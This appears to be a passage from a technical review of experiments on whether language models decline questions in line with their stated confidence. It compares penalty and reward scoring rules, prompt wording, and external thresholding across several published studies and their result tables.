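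The result is the average change in stated probability over all the questions, including those the model declined to answer. A change in the second conversation would come from the permission to decline, or from a decision the model had made but not yet written down. A change that appears only in the third conversation would suggest that the model adjusts its stated probability to fit the decision it has just made. A reply that already contains "I don't know" is likely to continue with a low number.

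The experimenter should also run the first conversation twice, because a model's ratings may vary a little between identical runs. This variation matters most when the experimenter looks only at the declined questions. If the model declines whenever its rating happens to come out low, those questions will show a drop from the first conversation even when the option to decline has no effect on the ratings. The average over all the questions doesn't have this problem.

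None of the studies in this section compared the confidence a model states with and without the option to decline. Kumaran and colleagues collected stated confidence only before they introduced the option. The other experiments changed the points for errors or for declining, usually with the option present throughout, and they show more about whether models choose to answer than about the confidence they state.

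### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* presents RiskEval, a test developed by researchers at the University of Southern California. They told each model that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, so the break-even probability of being right, λ/(1 + λ), ranged from 9% to 99%. The prompt asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply. A separate model call extracted both, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was right.

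The questions were all of GPQA Diamond, 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, and 128 from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The ten models included small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models and two models that reason at length before answering.

The models' decisions and stated probabilities changed little with the penalty λ, and the models kept answering almost every question. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, with scores covering penalties of 10 or more. Each score is the average number of points per question divided by 1 + λ, which keeps the largest penalties from outweighing the rest. On this scale, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the break-even threshold.

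| Model | Stated confidence, all penalties | Stated confidence, penalties of 10 or more | Score from the model's decisions | Score from a threshold on its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.6% | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.5% | 84.7% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.7% | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.2% | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
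| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.5% | 77.2% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.8% | 84.7% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 88.0% | 87.5% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 77.3% | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 93.4% | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The largest difference between the two confidence columns is 1.7 points. The first column includes the high penalties, so the gap between low and high penalties must be somewhat wider, but the researchers' plots are also nearly flat. The models declined so few questions that selection is unlikely to have hidden or created a shift. This is fairly good evidence that the size of a stated penalty doesn't change the probabilities these models state. Every prompt included "ABSTAIN", so these results can't show whether offering the option changes them.

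The researchers count how often a model's decision to answer or decline matches the threshold rule applied to its own stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, the match rate ranges from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to 62% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A high rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that often states near-certain confidence can answer nearly everything and still follow the rule. Gemini-2.5-Flash's confidence was far above its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.726.

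The paper measures each mismatch by its regret, the expected points a model loses by its choice, given its stated confidence. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91%. If it states 70% and answers anyway, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points, against 0 for declining, so its regret is 2.3. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 67% implies that it should have declined many of these questions.

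Part of the reason could be that the prompt mentioned "ABSTAIN" only in the scoring rule and then asked for a best answer. But a second prompt, which told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, hardly changed abstention, regret or stated confidence.

### Applying the threshold afterwards

In the last column of the table, a simple rule replaces each model's decision. It keeps the answer if the stated confidence reaches the break-even threshold and otherwise counts it as an abstention. All ten models lose fewer points under this rule, and GPT-5-nano's score rises from −0.688 to −0.004. The researchers conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but do not use it when deciding whether to answer.

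These scores can't establish whether the stated probabilities were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A program that declined every question would score 0, higher than all ten thresholded scores on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA at the same penalties, the threshold lifts three models above zero, but the best reaches only 0.007, or about 0.08 points per question at a penalty of 10. Most of the gain comes from answering fewer questions, so any rule that declined most questions would have produced most of it.

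Following the threshold rule can also lower a model's score if its stated confidence is too low. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano answered most problems correctly but stated an average confidence of only 81%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule 2% of the time, yet it scored slightly higher than it would have by following the rule (0.005 against 0.002).

### Answering, rating and deciding in separate calls

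One explanation for these decisions is that the model has to do too much in one reply. It has to solve the problem, estimate its chance of being right, and work out whether that chance justifies the risk. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six models from 2024, two each from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families.

The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 school and university subjects) and GPQA. Refusing always earned 0 points. In the two high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, so answering was better than refusing only if the chance of being right was above 89% or 80%. In the two low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 11%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time,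 so a model should never refuse in the low-risk settings.

When one prompt contained both the question and the scoring rule, the models often chose badly between answering and refusing. Under one extreme rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one had no penalty, they still refused some questions.

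Wu and colleagues tested whether the models could do the arithmetic at all by replacing the questions with a pure gamble, phrased in 100 ways. The models could pick one of four boxes at known odds or refuse. When picking a box could only lose, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. So these models could compare a gamble with refusing when that was the whole task, but mostly failed to when they also had a question to answer.

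The researchers then tried two ways of splitting the task into three steps: answering, estimating confidence and weighing the expected points. A stepwise prompt listed the steps for the model to carry out in one reply, and it gave no consistent benefit. Prompt chaining used a separate call for each step and passed each output to the next call. The table shows scores averaged over the six models, where 1 means every question right and 0 is the score for refusing everything.

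| Test | −8 for an error: rule not stated | −8: one prompt | −8: three calls | +8 for a right answer: rule not stated | +8: one prompt | +8: three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.619 | −0.573 | −0.162 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| MMLU | −0.412 | −0.361 | 0.012 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.800 |
| GPQA | −3.661 | −3.471 | −1.312 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.364 |

Stating the scoring rule barely helped until the task was split into separate calls. Some of the improvement again comes from models refusing more often in general, which is why scores fall in the low-risk settings. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA fell from 0.774 to 0.677 in the setting where a right answer earns 8 points and refusing never makes sense.

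GPT-4o did better than that. On MedQA, separate calls raised its score from 0.159 to 0.475 at the penalty of 8 and left its score in the low-risk setting about the same (0.884 and 0.893). It became more selective when errors were heavily penalized without refusing many questions when the penalty was small, as expected of a model that applies a threshold correctly.

Two sample replies from the paper show how the last step goes wrong. In both, the model states a confidence of 0.95 under the same scoring rule. In one, it computes 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it answers. In the other, it reasons in words that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain, and declines. A model's decisions can therefore change without any change in its stated confidence, and the scores in the table measure only the decisions.

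### Paying for "I don't know"

A scoring rule can also favour declining by giving points for it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using only prompts. Its main experiment gave GPT-5 mini the 14,267 questions in PopQA, which ask for short facts taken from the Wikidata database.

The plain prompt asked only for an answer. The other prompts asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 to four decimal places, and told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. After saying so, it still had to add a best guess and a confidence in that guess. There were three versions:

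- Under the penalty prompt, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.
- The reward prompt added 0.4 points for "I don't know".
- The full I-CALM prompt kept those points and added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

A reward for declining raises the break-even threshold just as a penalty for errors does. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses β and declining earns γ, then answering is better when p − (1 − p)β > γ, which gives

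p > (γ + β) / (1 + β).

The threshold is 50% under the penalty prompt and 70% under the other two. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results from the revised version of the paper. The last two columns are shares of all questions, computed from the columns before them.

| Prompt | Break-even threshold | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
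| Plain | – | 96.5% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Penalty | 50% | 84.8% | 48.6% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Reward | 70% | 68.9% | 41.8% | 40.1% | 28.8% |
| I-CALM | 70% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 36.4% | 20.0% |

Switching from the plain prompt to I-CALM reduced the model's right answers by about 10 points and its wrong answers by about 30. This is a much better trade-off than in the four-option experiment, where GPT-4o lost more right answers than wrong ones. However, the models and questions differ, and errors are easier to avoid when half of the answers are wrong to begin with.

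The gain under these prompts came from the model choosing which answers to put forward, not from learning or recalling more facts. When Zong and colleagues counted the best guesses along with the direct answers, the error rate stayed at about 55% under all three scoring prompts. Under I-CALM, the model held back 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

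GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern. It answered 99.6% of questions under the plain prompt but 53.1% under I-CALM, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 59.3% to 41.9%.

### The reward clause matters more than its size

Zong and colleagues also varied the points, setting the penalty to 0 or 1 and the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8. If GPT-5 mini applied the break-even rule, its coverage would depend only on the threshold. These are the results without the five principles.

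| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold, no penalty | Coverage, no penalty | Threshold, penalty of 1 | Coverage, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.8% | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 90% | 64.8% |

With a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.2 raises the threshold by 10 points and lowers coverage by 16 points. Increasing the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold by another 30 points but lowers coverage by only 4. In one comparison, the model answered fewer questions at the lower threshold, although it should have answered more. It answered 76.7% of the questions when the threshold was 20%, and 84.8% when the threshold was 50% but the prompt offered no reward.

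Those last 4 points may not mean much either. Multiplying every number in the scoring rule by 10, 100 or 1,000 doesn't change the threshold, but coverage under the reward prompt still ranged from 64.0% to 68.9%.

The first version of the paper also set one score at a time to an extreme value. Under the reward prompt, coverage (the share of questions answered) started at 67.9%. With a penalty of 100 for errors, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 99.4%, yet coverage was 68.4%. RiskEval found the same insensitivity on harder questions. With 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, the model should decline every question, but coverage fell only to 42.8%. The large reward for declining still affected coverage far more than the large penalty for errors.

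The five principles assign no points, so they leave the threshold at 70%, but they lowered coverage by another 12.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini seems to respond to what the prompt encourages and to follow the rule implied by the points only loosely. It also had no clear cut-off, and under the reward prompt it still answered questions at many confidence levels below 70%.

### Did GPT-5 mini's stated confidence move?

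Zong and colleagues say that their prompts make the model recalibrate its confidence as well as decline more often. Selection explains part of what they observed. Direct answers mostly had stated confidence between 0.8 and 1.0, while the best guesses given after "I don't know" clustered around 0.3. As the prompts encouraged declining more strongly, wrong answers with low or middling confidence moved from the direct answers to the best guesses.

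A better test is calibration over all the questions, including the model's best guesses. The questions are then the same under every prompt, so there is no selection effect. If the model gave the same answers with the same ratings under every prompt, this calibration figure would not change. The table compares it with calibration on answered questions alone.

| Prompt | GPT-5 mini, ECE on answered | GPT-5 mini, ECE on all | GPT-4o mini, ECE on answered | GPT-4o mini, ECE on all |
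|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.144 | 0.131 | 0.425 | 0.380 |
| Reward | 0.149 | 0.121 | 0.396 | 0.353 |
| I-CALM | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.359 | 0.330 |

Calibration error over all the questions fell in both models, so selection alone doesn't explain the improvement. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini, but its error was lower under I-CALM than under the penalty prompt at all four scales of the scoring rule. It ranged from 0.131 to 0.164 under the penalty prompt, from 0.109 to 0.121 under the reward prompt and from 0.104 to 0.116 under I-CALM. The improvement disappeared when errors carried no penalty. The error under the penalty-free prompts was 0.133 without a reward and between 0.120 and 0.156 with one.

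Selecting which questions to answer can make a model look more confident even when its ratings have fallen slightly overall. A rough calculation for GPT-5 mini shows this. If its stated confidence was too high throughout its range, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. From the penalty prompt to I-CALM, that average rose from about 66% to about 79% on answered questions but fell from about 58% to about 55% on all questions. The assumption looks reasonable even for the withheld guesses, since about 20% of them were right under I-CALM and their ratings clustered near 30%.

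It is harder to say what caused the fall, because GPT-5 mini always decided whether to answer before giving a rating, and it rated its best guesses only after writing "I don't know". From the penalty prompt to I-CALM, the share of questions rated after "I don't know" rose by 28 percentage points. If writing "I don't know" lowered each of those ratings by 10 points, the average over all the questions would fall by 2.8 points, about as much as the calculation suggests. But the model might equally have judged those answers less likely to be right before it declined. Since it rated every question under all three prompts, comparing the ratings question by question would show whether the fall is confined to questions it newly declined. Asking for the rating before the decision would then test whether the decision caused the fall.

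Whether a prompt announces points at all may matter more than which of these scoring rules it uses. The first version of the paper includes a prompt that asked for confidence and allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points. GPT-5 mini's ECE over all the questions was 0.209 under that prompt and 0.121 under the reward prompt, although its answers and best guesses were about equally accurate under both prompts. GPT-4o mini's ECE was about the same with or without points. It was between 0.375 and 0.385 under four wordings of a prompt with no points, and 0.380 when the prompt announced a penalty.

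### Asking for a number changes the decision

Asking for confidence also affects how often a model declines. When Zong and colleagues kept the reward for "I don't know" but stopped asking for confidence, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 67.9% to 29.8%. It declined nearly half of the questions it had answered correctly when asked for confidence. Its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 41.0% to 24.3%, but mainly because it answered so few. On those same questions, its error rate was even lower, 19.7%, when the prompt asked for confidence.

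The researchers take this to mean that stating a confidence keeps the model from becoming too cautious. A simpler possibility is that a prompt with a line for confidence looks like a request for an answer. Either way, an experimenter who asks for a confidence rating can't assume the model would have made the same decision without it. The paired test therefore needs a fourth conversation, in which the model decides without giving a rating.

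### A penalty, a reward and permission are different treatments

A model that maximised its expected score would treat a penalty for errors and a reward for declining as interchangeable. It would need the same 70% confidence to answer under a penalty of 2⅓ points with no reward as under a penalty of 1 point with a reward of 0.4. The experiments suggest that models treat the two differently. Larger penalties changed little in RiskEval or for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested made little use of a stated penalty until they could weigh it in a separate call. A clause offering points for "I don't know" had a large effect, even when the points were few.

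One likely reason is that a reward makes it explicit that declining is good. With a penalty, the model has to work that out, whereas the instructed thresholds that GPT-4o responded to required no such calculation. The reply formats also differ. In RiskEval, "ABSTAIN" replaces the answer, while on PopQA the model still gives its best guess after "I don't know", so it can decline and still be helpful. PopQA also tests recall of isolated facts, while Humanity's Last Exam often requires long reasoning. No experiment here changed one of these features while holding the others fixed. Separating the effect of an invitation to decline from that of the threshold would require varying both.

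Permission to decline has the least predictable effect on whether models answer when it is given alone. In the revised version of their paper, Zong and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed "I don't know" without mentioning points or principles. They used SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions. Without the option, all three models answered at least 99.6% of the questions. With it, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 61.8%, GPT-5 mini answered 15.7%, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered none. The prompt didn't ask for confidence, so these results can't show whether permission alone changes the probability a model states.

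## Do models decline because they are uncertain or because the wording invites it?

A prompt's wording strongly affects how often a model declines, while the model's uncertainty has some effect on which questions it declines. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish the effect of wording from that of uncertainty. A model that declines nine questions in ten might be uncertain about most of them, or the prompt might have made declining look like the expected reply.

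### From avoiding the extra option to overusing it

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model judges each answer on its own or only compares the listed answers with each other, which is enough for an ordinary multiple-choice test. When they replaced a listed answer with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. The models chose it too rarely, and the probability they gave it was a poor guide to how often that option was correct.

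Those models had learned only to predict text. Chat models are also trained on example conversations, and they can show the opposite tendency. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an answer option to logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some statements. They used 500 synthetic puzzles of up to 20 steps from a set called FLD and 500 shorter, human-written ones from a set called FOLIO. Half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never correct. These are the results from the paper's 2026 version.

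| Model | Puzzles | Right, true or false only | Right, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

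The option's label made little difference. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often as "Unknown". One reply included the explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed the rate at which models chose it by at most 4.1 points.

The researchers then took the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these puzzles and declined because of the extra option. But a guess between true and false is right half the time, so a model that could solve only a third of these puzzles and guessed the rest would get about 67%. The averages in the table also imply that the models got about 91% right when they did answer,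 so the puzzles they declined were mostly harder ones. They also declined more often as the number of steps grew.

The high rates may have another explanation. In the original FLD and FOLIO sets, "Unknown" is a real answer, used for conclusions that the statements neither prove nor refute. A model that finds no proof in either direction has some reason to give that answer, even when the puzzle has a solution. This would explain why, when the models were asked about their choice, 94.6% to 100% of their answers were that the puzzle was unanswerable, rather than that they were unable to solve it. It would also explain the results with random words, since a third option beside "true" and "false" would most obviously mean "neither". Ling and colleagues instead interpret the models' explanations as a false denial of their ability.

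The same models chose "Unknown" only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time on four sets of ordinary four-option questions, compared with 27% to 82% in the four-phase experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where the prompt also advised caution. The SimpleQA questions in that experiment were harder than most of these, but difficulty may not explain the whole gap. On LogiQA, one of the four sets, GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of the questions right but still chose "Unknown" just 5.6% of the time.

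Training on example conversations probably contributes to the effect. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 before and after this training. The two smaller models chose "Unknown" more often after training, while the two larger ones chose it about as often as before.

### Removing the right answer

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from 1,118 ten-option maths questions, so that abstaining was the only correct reply. The model reasoned step by step, then chose one of the other nine options or replied "ABSTAIN". To exclude questions the model couldn't solve, they looked separately at those it had answered correctly in every run while the right option was present. On these questions, the model could presumably work out the answer and see that it was missing from the list.

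The prompt set a score of 4 points for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and the researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer. They also compared three instructions: the scoring rule alone, advice to abstain when uncertain, and advice to abstain when no listed option is valid. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option on questions it could solve.

| Model | No valid option, penalty 0.5 | No valid option, penalty 1 | No valid option, penalty 2 | Scoring rule alone, penalty 1 | When uncertain, penalty 1 |
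|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 22.8% |

Changing the penalty moved these rates by at most 1.5 points, while the advice about invalid options lowered them by 8 to 30 points. But the penalties were unlikely to change the rates much. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of L, answering breaks even at a confidence of L/(4 + L), or 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. If a model detects that the correct answer is missing, it should give every listed option a probability near zero and abstain under all three penalties. It should answer under all three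 if it is confident in a wrong option.

The advice to abstain when uncertain helped much less than the better instruction and made GPT-4.1-mini worse, probably because a model that has solved the problem isn't uncertain about the answer. The better instruction included a warning that the list might be faulty, so it gave the model useful information as well as an invitation to abstain.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

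Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who also wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so developers who select models by their scores select models that guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they propose telling the model how a test scores errors and abstentions.

In their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The break-even threshold is again t, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rule from the first section.

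The researchers tried this on four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model abstained more as the threshold rose. On the penalty scale, all four had positive scores at a threshold of 0.5, from 0.14 for Claude to 0.46 for Gemini, but negative scores at 0.75 and 0.9. They would have done better by declining every question. The score on this scale is

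coverage × (accuracy when answering − t) / (1 − t),

so a negative score means that accuracy on the answered questions is below the threshold. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, these models were right less than 75% of the time.

Stating the scoring rule still helped. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. The score rose to 0.30 when GPT-5 answered each question twice and a further call withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. Without a stated rule, the same check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

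Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to a stated rule. They tested 11 frontier models with error penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions, and the models almost never abstained at any penalty. One possible reason is that their rule penalises errors, while Kalai and colleagues give credit for abstaining. I-CALM found that GPT-5 mini responded more to such credit. But Kalai and colleagues also tried error penalties in a small side test and report similar results, so the difference in results may come more from the questions than from the framing.

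### One line that names "I abstain"

A model that abstains more often when given a confidence threshold may not be comparing its confidence with that threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this by varying the threshold and the invitation to abstain separately. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used models published at three stages of training, called checkpoints, from each of four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), for a total of 12.

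Half of the short factual questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and half from PopQA. The prompts told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, a rule taken from Kalai and colleagues. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Another language model judged whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention.

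The table shows the percentage of 500 questions that the models declined. It includes the average of the 12 checkpoints, the finished versions of two of them, and three larger models that Moon tested as an extra.

| Model | No rule | Rule, t = 0.5 | Rule, 0.75 | Rule, 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line and rule, 0.5 | Line and rule, 0.75 | Line and rule, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
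| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Adding the rule to the line raised abstention from 54% to over 90%, but with both in place, raising the rule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern on PopQA, where offering points for "I don't know" mattered more than the number of points offered.

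The flat average is weak evidence by itself, because abstention that starts at 93% can rise by only 7 points. Abstention had more room to rise without the line, where it averaged only 24% at a threshold of 0.5, but it fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose to 0.9. The rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 also had room to rise with the line, since both models declined well under 70% of the questions, and the higher threshold raised their rates by about 3 points each.

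Moon also reworded the prompt while keeping the threshold at 0.75, and tried one prompt with no threshold. These are the averages for the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | Declined |
|---|---|
| Rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Plain paraphrase: answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
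| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong, 0.75 for "I don't know", which the model should say below 75% | 35% |
| No threshold: say "I don't know" if you do not know | 55% |
| Original rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Every prompt here except the one with no threshold sets the same break-even probability, so a model that followed the rule would decline the same questions each time. Instead, the checkpoints' average decline rate ranged from 9% to 91% across prompts.

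The "I abstain" line names a way of declining and also limits the model to an answer or that phrase. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, but the table suggests that naming a way to decline matters more. A request for short replies lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" with no limit on the reply raised it from 4% to 55%, about as much as the "I abstain" line did without a rule.

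### Declining at 50% and answering at 90%

A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence in its answer has changed. Under the original rule, Moon compared decisions on the same questions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions had at least one reversal, where the model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints.

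A low share doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, because a model that answers everything never reverses a decision. A high share is harder to reconcile with following the rule. The stated number might shift the model's estimate of its own answer, or small changes in the prompt might change close decisions in either direction. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling isn't the cause.

With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. The models' decisions in that format are consistent with following the rule if the models rate nearly all their answers as less than 50% likely to be right. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the lowest threshold, and it got only 32% of those right when forced to answer. Declining all of them would be better than answering all of them, but answering only the ones it was probably right about would be better still.

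### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare its estimate with the threshold. Moon tried to remove the first problem by giving the model the estimate. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its earlier answer, the probability that that answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked it to choose between "Give the answer" and "Abstain".

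The stated probabilities were 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the decision at the four values from 60% to 85%, and should leave it alone at 20%, 40% and 95%. If G(c, t) is the probability that the model puts on giving the answer when the stated probability is c, Moon's measure is

E is the mean of G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9) over c = 60, 70, 80 and 85, minus the mean of the same difference over c = 20, 40 and 95.

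A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, since a model with the right thresholds but gradual changes around them might score only 0.22. The checkpoints' average is low even compared with that score.

This result is clearest for OLMo 3, which relied almost entirely on the stated probability. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about equally on the stated probability and their own P(True) for the answer, so they partly disregarded the number they were given. When Moon removed the question and answer and referred only to an unspecified quiz answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints ranged from 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced questions with a pure gamble.

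Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a shorter, 20-question version with the answers shown. Both could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but the threshold had little effect when they had to judge their own answers. Their difficulty seems to be in forming or using their own estimate.

### Which questions the models decline

The models tend to answer the questions they are more likely to get right. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, Moon's 12 checkpoints answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. When told never to abstain, they got about 47% of all 500 right (calculated from the scores Moon gives for perfect selection). If the line had made models decline at random, their accuracy on the questions they answered would have stayed near 47%.

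Moon compared this selection with selection by P(True), measured in a fresh conversation about the answer the model gave when it had to answer. Using P(True) to select the same number of questions would have raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The models' choice of which few questions to answer therefore seems about as good as a choice based on P(True).

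Without the line, the comparison is less favourable and less reliable. For every 100 questions the checkpoints declined, they lost about 7 more right answers than if P(True) had chosen the same number to decline. Individual checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the average changed considerably depending on how Moon handled answers that differed between prompts. The result also depends partly on the model that graded the replies, because more than a third of the abstentions under the original rule didn't declare an abstention in their first sentence.

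The models' stated probabilities were only loosely connected to their decisions. Moon asked for the probabilities in a second turn, after the forced answer. The models gave answers rated above the threshold only about 6 percentage points more often than answers rated below it. Most stated probabilities were close to 100%, which left little variation that could predict the decisions.

Token-probability confidence was a better predictor of declining in GPT-4o, which declined far fewer questions at high confidence than at low confidence under a single wording. This is compatible with Moon's results. A model may have a rough ranking of its answers and a cut-off that depends on how the prompt presents declining. Inviting the model to decline would then lower coverage, but the model would still give the answers it ranked highest. The small checkpoints hardly adjusted their cut-off to the stated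 number, but GPT-4o and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to it, so Moon's flat averages may not apply to larger models.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, a separate program can. Moon took the answers the models gave when told never to abstain, measured P(True) for each, adjusted it with isotonic regression, and kept an answer only if the adjusted value was above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase coverage.

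The next table compares this program with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns t. The last three columns give points per question above the score for always abstaining. Perfect selection means answering exactly the questions the model would get right.

| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, program | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, program | Gain, line | Gain, program | Gain, perfect selection |
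|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The program's clear advantage is at 0.5, where it answers far more questions while keeping accuracy above the threshold. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. Even at 0.5, the program achieves less than half of the gain that perfect selection would give.

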